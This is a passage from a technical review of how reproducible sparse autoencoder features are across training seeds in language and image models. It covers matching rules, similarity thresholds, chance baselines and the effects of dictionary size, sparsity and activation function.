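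The choice between nearest neighbour and one-to-one assignment has made little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues applied both to the same SAEs and compared the sets of matched features. The number of features in both sets divided by the number in either was 0.978 ± 0.001. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that their shared fraction hardly changed when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm had paired most latents with their nearest neighbour, and the exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was paired with another latent, like $a_1$ in the table.

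Computing time is then a good reason to prefer nearest neighbour, because the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing two dictionaries with 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor. That is practical for one pair of SAEs, but 96 SAEs form 4,560 pairs. One-to-one assignment is still the better choice when a researcher suspects one dictionary has several near-copies of a latent and the other has only one, since nearest neighbour would count every copy as shared.

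### Average similarity scores

Some studies report an average similarity instead of a shared fraction, which avoids choosing a threshold. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages the nearest-neighbour values:

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos\big(d_i^A, d_j^B\big)$$

Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which averages over the best one-to-one assignment instead:

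$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big|\langle d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\rangle\big|}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert\,\lVert d_{\pi(i)}^B\rVert}$$

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity. With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs. For the SAEs in the table, MMCS is 0.85 from A to B and 0.60 from B to A, and PW-MCC is 0.55 in either direction.

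The absolute value in PW-MCC comes from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, in which the sign of a recovered component is arbitrary. It suits SAEs less well because a latent's activation can't be negative, so two latents with opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions. PW-MCC still treats them as a perfect match. Keeping the sign is better for testing whether two latents represent the same feature.

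An average similarity can also hide how many latents two runs share. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest are perpendicular. At a threshold of 0.7, the shared fraction is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second, where the remaining latents have no counterpart in the other run.

Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on synthetic data, where they knew the true features and could also score how well an SAE recovered them. When the SAE had as many latents as there were true features, the two scores rose together during training. With 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs (PW-MCC) was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same true feature about equally well and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, both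 scores fell, to 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement. A low PW-MCC can therefore mean either that the runs missed the true features or that they found them but had more latents than they needed.

### Matching by firing, explanation or effect

Comparing decoder vectors is most informative when both SAEs take the same activations as input. It can also work between neighbouring layers of one model, where Gerasimov and colleagues found matches at a cosine similarity of 0.7 much more often for stable features than for unstable ones. But separately trained language models have no shared set of axes, so a direction in one has no fixed meaning in another. Cosine similarity also doesn't directly measure which inputs make a latent fire. Three other kinds of evidence can help with these problems.

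Co-activation compares when two latents fire. The researcher runs both SAEs on the same text and calculates, for each pair of latents, either the correlation between their activations or the overlap between the sets of tokens on which they fire:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\text{tokens on which both fire}}{\text{tokens on which at least one fires}}$$

Suppose two latents each fire on 1,000 tokens out of a million and share 600 of them. Their overlap is 600 of the 1,400 tokens on which either fires, or 0.43. If they fired independently, they would share about one token on average, so 0.43 is strong evidence that they are related, but it doesn't establish that they represent the same feature. A latent for legal citations and a latent for abbreviations would often fire together and still add different directions to the reconstruction. The overlap also depends on the text, and a rare latent may fire too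 few times for the overlap to be reliable.

Explanations are easier to compare but less precise. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, had a language model write an explanation of each latent, and had a language model rate how similar the paired explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity:

| Cosine similarity | Share of matched pairs | Average rating |
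|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 1.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 6.0% | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 8.7% | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1 | 83.3% | 8.3 |

The rating doubles between the last two rows, so latents with similar directions tend to get similar descriptions. But the top range is too wide to show whether 0.7 is the right threshold, or whether pairs at 0.65 are already as alike as pairs at 0.95.

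Paulo and Belrose give examples of pairs above and below the matching threshold. At a cosine of 0.75, both explanations were about percent signs. At 0.44, one latent's explanation was about abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, while its partner's was "Punctuation marks." They chose the second pair, like the Supreme Court one, for its contrast. Matching by explanation alone could instead merge distinct features. Cunningham and colleagues found three apostrophe latents in a single dictionary that could easily all be described as "apostrophes", and a matcher that used only the descriptions would treat them as interchangeable.

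The third option is to compare how latents affect the language model. A researcher can delete one latent's contribution from the activations, record how the model's predictions change, and check whether deleting its partner in the other SAE changes them in the same way. A substitution test goes further by putting the partner in the latent's place. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript that uses both tests to evaluate direction-based matching rules. Comparing effects comes closest to testing whether a claim about the model would hold with a different SAE, because such claims are usually about a latent's effect. But it takes a lot of compute, since every latent needs its own set of runs through the model. Two latents can also have similar effects without representing the same feature, for instance if both make the letter "s" more likely. Song and colleagues leave functional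 equivalence to future work, and nearly all the published agreement figures use cosine similarity.

### What a threshold of 0.7 allows

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, roughly halfway between identical and perpendicular. Projecting one latent's unit vector onto the other's preserves $0.7^2$, or 49%, of its squared length. Two latents at the threshold can therefore differ in slightly more than half of what they add to the reconstruction.

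The rule also isn't transitive. Put three latents from three SAEs in one plane, with A at 0°, B at 45° and C at 90°. The cosine of 45° is 0.707, so A matches B and B matches C, but A and C are perpendicular. In general, two latents that both have a similarity of at least $\theta$ with a third can have a similarity to each other as low as

$$2\theta^2 - 1$$

which is −0.02 when $\theta$ is 0.7. Guaranteeing that A and C also match at 0.7 would require a threshold of about 0.92 for the other two pairs.

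The perpendicular case is the worst, but a more typical case fails too. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, if A and C each have similarity 0.7 with B but differ from it in unrelated directions, the similarity between A and C is about $0.7 \times 0.7$, or 0.49. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a chain of matches across many SAEs that the first and last runs found the same feature. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the chain by comparing every run directly with one anchor run, but two latents that match the same anchor latent may not match each other, and a different anchor may give a different list of stable features.

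Raising the threshold can only remove matches. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it for several types of SAE, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose in every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between training recipes therefore depend less on the choice of threshold than the percentages do.

The percentage of pairs counted as shared is more sensitive to the threshold when many pairs lie near it. In Song and colleagues' table, raising the threshold from 0.34 to 0.58 would lower the percentage from 92% to 83%. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of pairs, one with high similarity and one with low. If few pairs fall between the clusters, moving a threshold slightly within that gap should have little effect. But the pairs on which their two assignments agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, which suggests that a threshold of 0.7 falls within the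 upper cluster.

A threshold that falls among the scores can make individual verdicts very unstable. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) illustrate this with an experiment in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* They planted 384 known features in a 100-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on combinations of them, using three seeds. Each planted feature's score was its highest absolute cosine similarity with any latent, and it counted as recovered if the score reached 0.927. This threshold, which follows a rule from earlier work, corresponds to a third of the angle between the two closest planted features.

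About 55% of the features changed status across the seeds, meaning that at least one SAE recovered them and at least one did not, yet the mean score differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. The mean was about 0.90, just under the threshold, so a small shift in a feature's score could change its status. Comparing the number of recovered features also misses most of the turnover. Between two of the seeds, 151 features changed status, but gains largely cancelled losses, so the number recovered changed by only 31.

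The 55% figure does not apply to the usual 0.7 rule. At a threshold of 0.8, each seed recovered 97% or 98% of the features, so no more than 7% could have changed status. The experiment also compared latents with planted features rather than with latents from another SAE, and its seed controlled the training data as well as the starting weights. The work is a preprint by two independent researchers, who state that AI agents drafted most of it, including the proofs, the experiment code and the text. Nobody else has reproduced the measurements, but the arithmetic behind the instability is simple enough to make it credible. Researchers can guard against this instability by plotting all the similarities before choosing a threshold, and by reporting how many individual features change status as well as the change in the total.

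### Blanks for a matching rule

A matching rule needs to be tested on unrelated dictionaries, because with thousands of latents to choose from, even these will contain some similar pairs. Chemists do a similar check when they run a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance they are measuring, through the whole procedure to find out how much of every other reading is background.

The first baseline is a dictionary of random directions. The cosine similarity between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and variance $1/d$. If we take the second vector as the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to one and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. With 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

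A matching rule keeps the largest of $F$ such values, where $F$ is the number of latents in the other dictionary. For large $d$ the values are roughly normal, and the chance that one of them exceeds $t$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. The largest of $F$ values lies about where one exceedance is expected:

$$F e^{-t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2\ln F}$$

Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the chance level:

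$$\cos_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

The SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues have 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, which gives $\sqrt{19.4/768}$, or about 0.16. This approximation is slightly high, and the typical value is nearer 0.14. A larger dictionary raises the value very little, because it depends on the logarithm of the dictionary size.

A similarity of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero in this space, so random directions would essentially never match at the usual threshold. The chance level is more useful for interpreting latents that fall below the threshold. The latent for country names in Supreme Court citations had a similarity of 0.10 with its assigned partner, no better than chance. Latents whose encoder and decoder assignments disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33, about twice the chance level, so many of them may be related to their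 partners without being the same feature.

The chance level also matters for average scores, especially in small synthetic tests. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered the features with a score of 0.97 and a standard ReLU SAE with a score of 0.63. The standard SAE may have done little better than chance, because in 8 dimensions the best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.68 with a given feature, and requiring one-to-one matches lowers the average only somewhat.

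Random directions are a lenient baseline, however, because they spread evenly through the space and real decoder vectors may not. If the decoder vectors effectively occupied only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give a chance level of 0.44. A stricter baseline would use random vectors with the same overall spread as the trained dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a second blank that tests much more of the procedure. They gave GPT-2, an older open language model from OpenAI, random weights and trained SAEs on its activations with the same settings as before. This model still received real text, and its activations depended on which tokens it read. If SAEs agreed across seeds as well on this model as on the trained one, their agreement would reflect the text or the SAE method itself, not anything the language model had learned.

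Over a wide range of thresholds, a large share of features was stable in SAEs trained on the real GPT-2, while the stable share collapsed for the random model and most of its features were unstable. Explanation scores for the random model could still be high, as Heap and colleagues had also found, because a latent that fires on one particular word is easy to explain, and a random network's activations still carry information about which word it read.

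The result supports using agreement between seeds to check automatic explanations, and it is evidence against the worry that any two SAEs trained on the same text would agree. But it comes from one small model, so it would be worth repeating the control on other models or layers. It also concerns shares of a dictionary rather than individual features, so a particular stable feature in a trained model could still owe more to the text than to what the model learned.

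### Counting latents or counting firings

A shared fraction normally gives every latent one vote, whether it fires on one token in fifty or one in a million. The alternative is to weight each latent by how often it fires:

$$S_\omega = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i m_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, and $m_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ has a match and 0 otherwise. $S_\omega$ weights each latent by how often it fires, whereas the ordinary shared fraction counts all latents equally. $S_\omega$ is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen firing comes from a latent with a match.

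The share of latents that are unstable can differ noticeably from the share of firings they produce. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. The average across all latents was 0.39%, since 64 of 16,384 were active per token. In their SAEs of this type, 9.8% of latents were unstable and 52% were stable. By these rates, the unstable latents produced about 4.5% of the firings and the stable ones about 59%.

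Average similarity scores also rise when latents are weighted by how often they fire. Song and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group of latents in their TopK SAE, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent group. Averaging over all latents equally gives about 0.83, while weighting each group by its approximate firing rate gives about 0.89 for the same dictionaries.

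Weighting latents by how often they fire may not always raise the match rate. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most rarely firing latents tended to have no counterpart in any other seed. But a significant number of their unmatched latents fired more often than latents with a counterpart in every seed, so a few very active unmatched latents could lower the weighted rate.

Which count to use depends on the claim. Weighting latents by firing rate is better for estimating how much of an SAE's everyday activity would look familiar after retraining. Counting latents equally is better when the dictionary is treated as a list of the model's features, because each entry is a claim about the model, however rarely it fires. Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores can favour dominant patterns over rare ones that matter, such as features for minority groups or languages with little training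 text. An auditor searching for a feature related to lying has the same problem, because the feature might fire on very few tokens and losing it would hardly affect a weighted score.

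## Repeating the training with only the seed changed

The simplest precision study of an SAE measures repeatability by changing only the seed between runs. Two groups have used enough seeds to follow individual features from run to run. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96. In both studies, the seed set only the SAE's starting weights, and every run used the same activations in the same order. Someone repeating the training independently would probably also change the data order, so there is no reason to expect better agreement in ordinary use than these studies found.

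### Early reports of stable features

Earlier work had given researchers some reason to expect good agreement. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. They took no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they compared features across models and wrote that the results suggest features have "some existence beyond individual models". If features carry over from one model to another, they ought to reappear when an SAE is retrained on the same model with a new seed.

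In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with three losses, using two seeds for each. For each latent, they computed its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other seed's SAE. The standard SAEs, which reconstruct activations under an L1 penalty, learned similar features from both seeds.

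By contrast, SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's final output learned quite different features from the two seeds. Braun and colleagues concluded that many sets of features can lead to the same output. Also requiring the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals made the features similar across seeds again. This was evidence, as early as 2024, that agreement between seeds depends on how tightly the loss constrains the solution.

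The highest overlap reported in this period was between two SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds, which shared more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute this figure to Braun and colleagues and to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Leask and colleagues doubted that SAEs find one true set of features, but their argument was about dictionary size, not seeds.

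### Nine SAEs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs instead, training two with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth feedforward network in Pythia-160M. They used text from the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training corpus. They counted a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for the larger Llama pair.

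Comparing a single pair of SAEs can't show how likely an individual feature is to return in a new run. A shared fraction of 42% could mean that every feature has a 42% chance of returning, or that 42% of the features return every time and the rest never do. The same ambiguity applies to the 30% for Llama.

Training with more seeds can separate these possibilities, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. They matched latents between all 36 pairs of the nine SAEs, took each SAE in turn as the base, and counted its latents that had no match in any of the others. They repeated the count for every smaller group of two or more SAEs to see how the number fell as they added runs. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of the base SAE's latents still had no match in the other eight.

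That is about 11,500 latents in each dictionary. Across the nine dictionaries, roughly 103,000 latents appeared in only one run, more than three times the number in a single dictionary.

In a January 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose took the 42% to mean that close to 60% of learned features may depend on the seed. The nine-run result lets us divide the 58% of latents that were missing from the second SAE. Those that appeared in at least one of the other seven SAEs make up about 23% of all latents, and those that appeared in none make up 35%.

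### What the 42% average hides

Suppose every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run. It would be missing from one run with probability 0.58, and from all eight other runs with probability

$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

Only 1.3% of latents, or about 420 per dictionary, would then have no match in any of the eight runs. The observed share is 35%, which is 27 times as high. If every feature had the same chance of returning, that chance would have to be about 12% to leave 35% of latents unmatched after eight runs, and two SAEs would then share only 12% of their latents.

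Features must therefore differ in how likely they are to return. If feature $i$ has reappearance probability $p_i$, the expected share of latents missing from all of $m$ other runs is the average of $(1-p_i)^m$ over the dictionary:

$$\text{missing}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^m$$

When $m$ is 1, this is one minus the average reappearance probability and gives no other information about the features. As $m$ grows, features that return fairly often contribute less and less to the sum, and most of it comes from features that hardly ever return.

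The simplest mixture that fits both of Paulo and Belrose's numbers has two groups, with 35% of the latents never returning and the other 65% returning some of the time. The second group must account for all the matches in a typical pair of runs, so its latents return with an average probability of $0.42/0.65$, or about 65%. Almost none of them would be missing from all eight other runs, because $0.35^8$ is about 0.02%. In this mixture, 42% is the average over both groups, and no individual latent has that chance of returning.

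The true distribution is certainly less tidy. The 65% is an average, and we can't tell from these two numbers how widely the features in the second group vary. Some of the 35% may also return occasionally, since a feature with a 10% chance of returning in any given run would be missing from all eight other runs 43% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose have some evidence that some latents found in one SAE would never appear in another. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and a power law plus a constant fit the decline significantly better than a power law alone. The constant represents the share that would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained, whereas a power law alone would eventually fall to zero. But the fit covers only groups of two to nine SAEs, all drawn from the same nine runs, so it is weak evidence about what a hundred runs would find.

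EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, also published an undated account of what appears to be the same experiment, with different numbers. In that account, two SAEs shared 53% of their latents, and adding a third lowered the unmatched share from 47% to 35%. If every latent had been equally likely to have a match, the share would have fallen to $0.47^2$, or 22%. The third SAE matched only about a quarter of the latents that had no match in the second, compared with the 53% of all latents that the second matched. These runs show that a latent with no match in one SAE is less likely than average to have a match in the next.

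The two accounts give the same pattern but different percentages. Both describe the same model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule, yet one gives 35% after three SAEs and the other gives 35% after nine. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the 42% may not be exact.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues directly measured the distribution of reappearance probabilities. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, using the same billion tokens of web text for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of which were active per token. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it.

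The mean was about 0.75. They classed 52.2% of latents as stable, which in practice means a match in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs. Another 9.8% were unstable, with matches in at most four. The remaining 38% were in between.

The equal-chance assumption fails here too. If every latent had a 75% chance of returning, the number of matches would average 71 out of 95, with a standard deviation of

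$$\sqrt{95 \times 0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 4.2$$

More than half of the latents were stable, whereas hardly any would be if a count of 91 were almost five standard deviations above the average.

Between the two extremes are the 38% of latents that return with some seeds but not others. They return about 60% of the time on average, an estimate based on the overall mean and the sizes of the other groups. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the middle as having relatively few features, which is fair in the sense that these latents are spread over nine tenths of the range.

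Their paper also gives counts near the two ends of the range, for latents whose automatic explanations scored well:

| Reappearance probability | Latents |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,020 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 220 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 and above | 6,547 |

Both end groups are much larger than their neighbours. But over a thousand latents fall just below the cut-off for stability, and they hardly differ from those just above it.

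The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the same paper's comparison of models and layers lists GPT-2 layer 7, with the same dictionary size, at 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable instead of 52.2% and 9.8%. It is safest to treat the stable share as roughly half.

If a researcher trains one more SAE, a latent with a match in it has about a 69% chance of being stable, because stable latents supply about 0.52 of the 0.75 average. A latent without a match has at most a 10% chance of being stable and slightly less than a 40% chance of being unstable, and otherwise belongs to the middle group. One repeat run is therefore better at ruling out stability than at establishing it, and a single missing match doesn't show that a feature will never return.

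A single dictionary also understates how many features rarely return, because each run finds only a small fraction of them. An SAE in this study has about 1,600 unstable latents. If each corresponding feature appears in at most one run in twenty, there must be at least 32,000 such features for each run to find 1,600. By the same reasoning, the roughly 8,550 stable latents in a dictionary come from a pool of no more than about 9,000 features. The calculation is rough because it treats matching latents as identical, which a cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't guarantee. Still, most features in a list pooled from many runs would probably be ones that few runs found, even though such features account for a minority of the latents in any one run.

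### Why the studies report different averages

Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their latents, while the average GPT-2 latent in the later study had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. These percentages measure nearly the same thing, because the average chance of reappearing is the fraction of latents the anchor is expected to share with another run. Based on the GPT-2 figures, between 7% and 20% of latents would not appear in any of eight other runs, compared with 35% for Pythia.

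The studies differ in several ways that could affect agreement:

| | Paulo and Belrose: Pythia | Paulo and Belrose: Llama | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Site | Output of the sixth feedforward network | A feedforward network | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 131K | 16,384 |
| SAEs trained | 9 | 2 | 96 |
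| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Average agreement | 42% | 30% | 75% |

Differences in language model and dictionary size can't explain most of the gap between the Pythia and GPT-2 results, although Paulo and Belrose did find that agreement across seeds fell as dictionaries grew. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-160M, almost the same model that Paulo and Belrose used, with the same dictionary size of 32,768 latents. They took activations from the residual stream at three layers. Between 53% and 57% of the latents were stable and only 8% to 11% were unstable, much as in their GPT-2 SAEs. Far fewer features failed to reappear than in Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

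The amount of training doesn't explain the gap either. Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens and found that longer training raises agreement, so their SAEs should have agreed more, not less.

Part of the explanation may be where in the network the SAEs were trained. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on feedforward outputs with SAEs trained on the residual stream. The feedforward SAEs agreed better across seeds in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia. The effect of the site therefore depends on the model, so no single fixed correction can account for it.

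The matching rule probably matters as well, mainly because Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match. The choice between one-to-one assignment and nearest neighbour hardly affects the result. The encoder requirement can only remove matches, and it could remove many if a lot of their pairs were close to the threshold, as the average similarity of 0.72 suggests. The two groups could settle the question by applying each other's rule to the SAEs they already have.

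The still higher figure of over 90% comes from early GPT-2 studies, which, as Paulo and Belrose point out, used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. Dictionary size is a doubtful explanation for the result of Braun and colleagues, whose SAEs started with 46,080 latents, though only about 26,000 were still active in the standard SAE they examined most closely. The activation function is a more convincing explanation, because two papers, by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, compared both types on GPT-2 and found that ReLU SAEs agreed better across seeds. The early reports were therefore probably right about the SAEs of their time. Researchers then moved to TopK because it reconstructs activations better, and the earlier evidence of stability didn't carry over to the new SAEs.

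Sharing a seed can also make SAE features seem more reproducible than they are. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's widely used public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, and a separate group had reported success in matching its features between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the successful matching probably depended on that. Latents that start with identical weights may stay similar for that reason alone, so anyone measuring agreement between published SAEs should first check their seeds.

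## Changing dictionary size, sparsity, architecture and data

A training choice can change how well runs that differ only in seed agree with each other, and it can also produce a different dictionary than another setting would. Intermediate precision concerns the second effect, but most published SAE experiments measure the first, by training several seeds at each setting and measuring how well the runs at that setting agree.

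### Larger dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose varied the number of latents in their Pythia-160M SAEs and kept everything else fixed. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents as the dictionary grew. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in image models. They trained SAEs with three seeds per setting, where the seed controlled both the starting weights and the data order, and measured the average cosine similarity of decoder vectors after one-to-one matching. For TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the average fell from 0.89 with 3,072 latents to 0.78 with 6,144 and 0.60 with 12,288.

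The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. Each cell below gives the unstable share of latents and then the stable share, for TopK SAEs on three language models:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 6.6% / 44.0% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
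| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

Larger dictionaries agreed better at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, but worse at the later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma. In synthetic tests, Song and colleagues found that agreement fell when an SAE had either too few or too many latents for the number of true features. This could explain the difference if early layers contain more features than 16,384 latents can cover, so that extra latents help there and hurt elsewhere. The explanation can't be checked against the true number of features because nobody knows it.

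Almost half the latents in the largest Pythia SAEs at layer 7 are unstable. The neighbouring settings look nothing like this, so it may be a training failure. For example, many latents may have died early in training. Such latents keep roughly the random directions they started with, which would not match anything in another run.

The number of stable latents can also rise while their share falls. At layer 18 of Gemma, the stable share fell from 68% to 51% as the dictionary quadrupled, but the number of stable latents rose from about 11,200 to about 33,400. Someone who wants a long list of reproducible features might therefore train a large dictionary with several seeds and discard the latents that don't recur across seeds. A smaller dictionary is safer for someone with only one run who wants to treat each latent as a finding. The counts may overstate the gain, though, because nearest-neighbour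 matching counts near-copies of a feature separately.

Some of the size effect may be due to undertraining. If the number of training tokens and the number of latents active per token stay fixed, quadrupling the dictionary makes each latent fire a quarter as often on average, so it has a quarter as many examples to learn from. Training larger dictionaries for longer would give a fairer test of size.

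### What happens to features between sizes

Leask and colleagues studied whether a small dictionary's features reappear in a larger one, which comparing seeds at each size doesn't show. Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a large SAE into a small one trained on the same activations and checks whether the reconstruction improves.

Adding some latents from a large SAE to a small one lowers the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents, because they carry information that the small SAE had missed. Adding others, called reconstruction latents, raises the error because the small SAE already represents the same information. For example, if an activation contains 2 units of some direction and the small SAE already reconstructs them, a copy of that latent from the large SAE adds another 2 units, and the reconstruction overshoots. Reconstruction latents help only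 if they replace their counterparts in the small SAE. Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity to tell the two kinds apart. A large-SAE latent was usually novel if its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the small SAE was below 0.7.

A larger dictionary therefore contains new features as well as new versions of old ones. The new versions are often more specific, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation where a larger one has separate latents for commas and full stops.

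Leask and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs whose input data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. One meta-SAE with 2,304 latents reconstructed the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using about four latents for each vector. In their best-known example, a latent for Einstein decomposed into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The meta-SAE's latents often resembled those of a smaller SAE. A larger dictionary may therefore contain combinations of simpler features, so increasing its size doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a set of indivisible units. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the Einstein latent may contain information that its parts don't capture.

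Splitting also makes matching between sizes harder. Suppose a broad latent points along the sum of $m$ specific latents of unit length, and each pair of these has cosine similarity $s$. The similarity between the broad latent and each specific one is then

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)s}{m}}$$

If the specific latents are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the broad latent and each specific one is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.71 for a two-way split and 0.58 for a three-way split. At the usual threshold of 0.7, a feature that splits three ways would seem to have disappeared. If the specific latents have a pairwise similarity of 0.5, even a six-way split gives 0.76, and all six would count as matches for the same broad latent.

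Choi and colleagues found a similar case in CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. With their own training method, a latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six latents in a dictionary four times as large. The six latents covered details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Their similarity was about 0.5 to each other and between 0.65 and 0.75 to the original latent. ReLU and TopK SAEs instead kept a nearly identical retriever latent at both sizes, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98.

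The same contrast held across the dictionaries. Choi and colleagues took the latents that agreed well across seeds in the small dictionary and found that 45–55% had at least two counterparts in the large one with their own method, compared with 12–37% with ReLU and a much lower share with TopK. How much features split therefore depends on the training method as well as on dictionary size. The large dictionary also had about 128 active latents, up from about 32 in the small one, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

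### The number of active latents

Allowing more latents to fire on each token improves reconstruction but usually lowers agreement between seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80 in their TopK SAEs on GPT-2, explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902. The unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, and the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. They suggest that a tighter limit on active latents reduces the number of equally good solutions that training can reach. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that agreement fell as $k$ rose.

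The image models show that this trend can reverse. These are the average decoder similarities for the TopK SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained on CLIP:

| Latents | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 12,288 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Agreement improved with fewer active latents in the smallest dictionary, but in the largest it was worst with the fewest active latents. A shortage of training examples could explain this too. The CLIP SAEs were trained on roughly a quarter of a billion activations, and with 32 of 12,288 latents active at a time, each latent fired on average about a third as often during training as in the GPT-2 SAEs with $k = 32$. Lowering $k$ won't necessarily make features more reproducible, so researchers would need to test several values at the dictionary size they plan to use.

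### ReLU, TopK and the cost in reconstruction

The activation function has a larger effect than $k$ in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained five types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. These are most of their results:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
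| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
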